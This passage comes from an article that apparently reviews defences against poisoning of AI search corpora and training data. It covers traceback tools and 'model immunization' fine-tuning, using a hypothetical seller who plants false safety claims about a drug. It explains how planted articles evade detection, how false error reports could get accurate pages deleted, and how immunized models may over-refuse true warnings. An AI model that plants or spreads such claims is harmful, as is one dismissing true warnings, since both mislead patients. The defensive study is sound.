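where *E* measures how closely the passage matches the question in the search system, *S* how well a language model can predict the question from the passage, and *G* how probable the passage makes the wrong answer. The tool puts the three measures on a common scale, then divides the passages into two groups and blames the group with the higher scores. Its tests covered 15 attacks, some of them designed to evade it. The arithmetic always produces a higher-scoring group, so an operator still has to establish that a document caused the error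 at all.

Neither tool needs access to the internals of a commercial model, and both search only the passages closest to the question, which keeps computation low. Cui and Liu's method can single out part of a passage, so an operator could use it to remove a false comment from a long Reddit thread without losing the good advice in the rest. The operator must have kept a log of the exact text the model received.

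Traceback can also help distinguish retrieval errors from training errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest removing the suspect passages and asking the question again. If the wrong answer persists, they conclude that an attack on the retrieval corpus did not cause it. In the velmoss case, a persistent error could still mean that the seller's articles had reached the training data, which deleting them from the index would not fix. For persistent errors, the researchers propose adding an accurate passage written to rank highly for the question. This can correct the answer, but only while the system retrieves that passage.

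These tools find text that supports the reported answer, whether or not the answer is false. Zhang and colleagues assume that users report errors honestly. If the velmoss seller reported a correct warning as a mistake, a traceback tool could identify the pharmacists' pages as the source, and an operator who deleted those pages automatically would remove accurate information, as the seller wanted. A person or an independent source has to confirm that an answer is wrong before anyone removes documents.

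The larger limitation is that someone must first notice the error. A patient who reads that velmoss is safe, with a link to an article that agrees, has little reason to report it. Traceback can therefore help repair a corpus only after someone discovers a falsehood. It is most useful if the operator then checks the publisher's other pages, since a seller with one planted article probably has more.

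Tracing a learned falsehood to its training documents is much harder. Existing methods usually require the model's parameters or the gradients from training, which only the developer has.

### Training models on labelled falsehoods

A developer could train a model to reject falsehoods, including ones it has never seen, instead of checking each answer. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, call this model immunization. They fine-tuned four models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on a mix of 1,611 false claims that fact-checkers had debunked, each with a correction, and 30,609 ordinary questions and answers.

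They then tested the models on 200 other false claims. On average, the models rejected 45.8% before the training and 76.0% after it. MMLU scores fell by only half a point. In one model, doubling the share of false claims from 5% to 10% raised the rejection rate from 79.0% to 83.5%. Doubling it again added only 1.5 points and lowered the MMLU score by nearly two points.

So the training extends to unseen claims, but less well to unfamiliar subjects. A model trained only on health falsehoods rejected 84.2% of false claims about health, compared with 68.5% in science and 61.8% in politics. The science and politics figures are still above the original models' overall average, though some subjects may have been easier to begin with.

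All 200 test claims were false, so a model could improve its score by rejecting more claims, whether true or false. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the training may make models too quick to refuse and leave that question to future work. The stable MMLU scores are only partly reassuring, because choosing an answer from a list is different from deciding whether to reject a user's statement. The training would have made an immunized model more dangerous if the model dismissed a true warning about velmoss as a health scare.

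The results also seem unlikely to carry over to planted claims. The researchers argue that models can learn the style of misinformation, such as vague appeals to experts and alarming language, but a seller who imitates ordinary medical writing avoids that style. A model can also reject many of the fact-checkers' claims because they contradict what it has already learned, but a model poisoned with the velmoss claim has learned that this claim is true.

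A model trained on labelled falsehoods may still learn them as facts. Raza and colleagues warn that without clear labels the training would become a form of poisoning, and Slocum's models learned plausible false facts even from documents with a notice that they were false. Pairing each claim with a correction may work better than a notice, because it trains the model to give the true answer. A direct test would be to plant a false claim in a model, immunize the model with unrelated falsehoods, then measure how often it rejects the planted claim and how often it rejects true ones.
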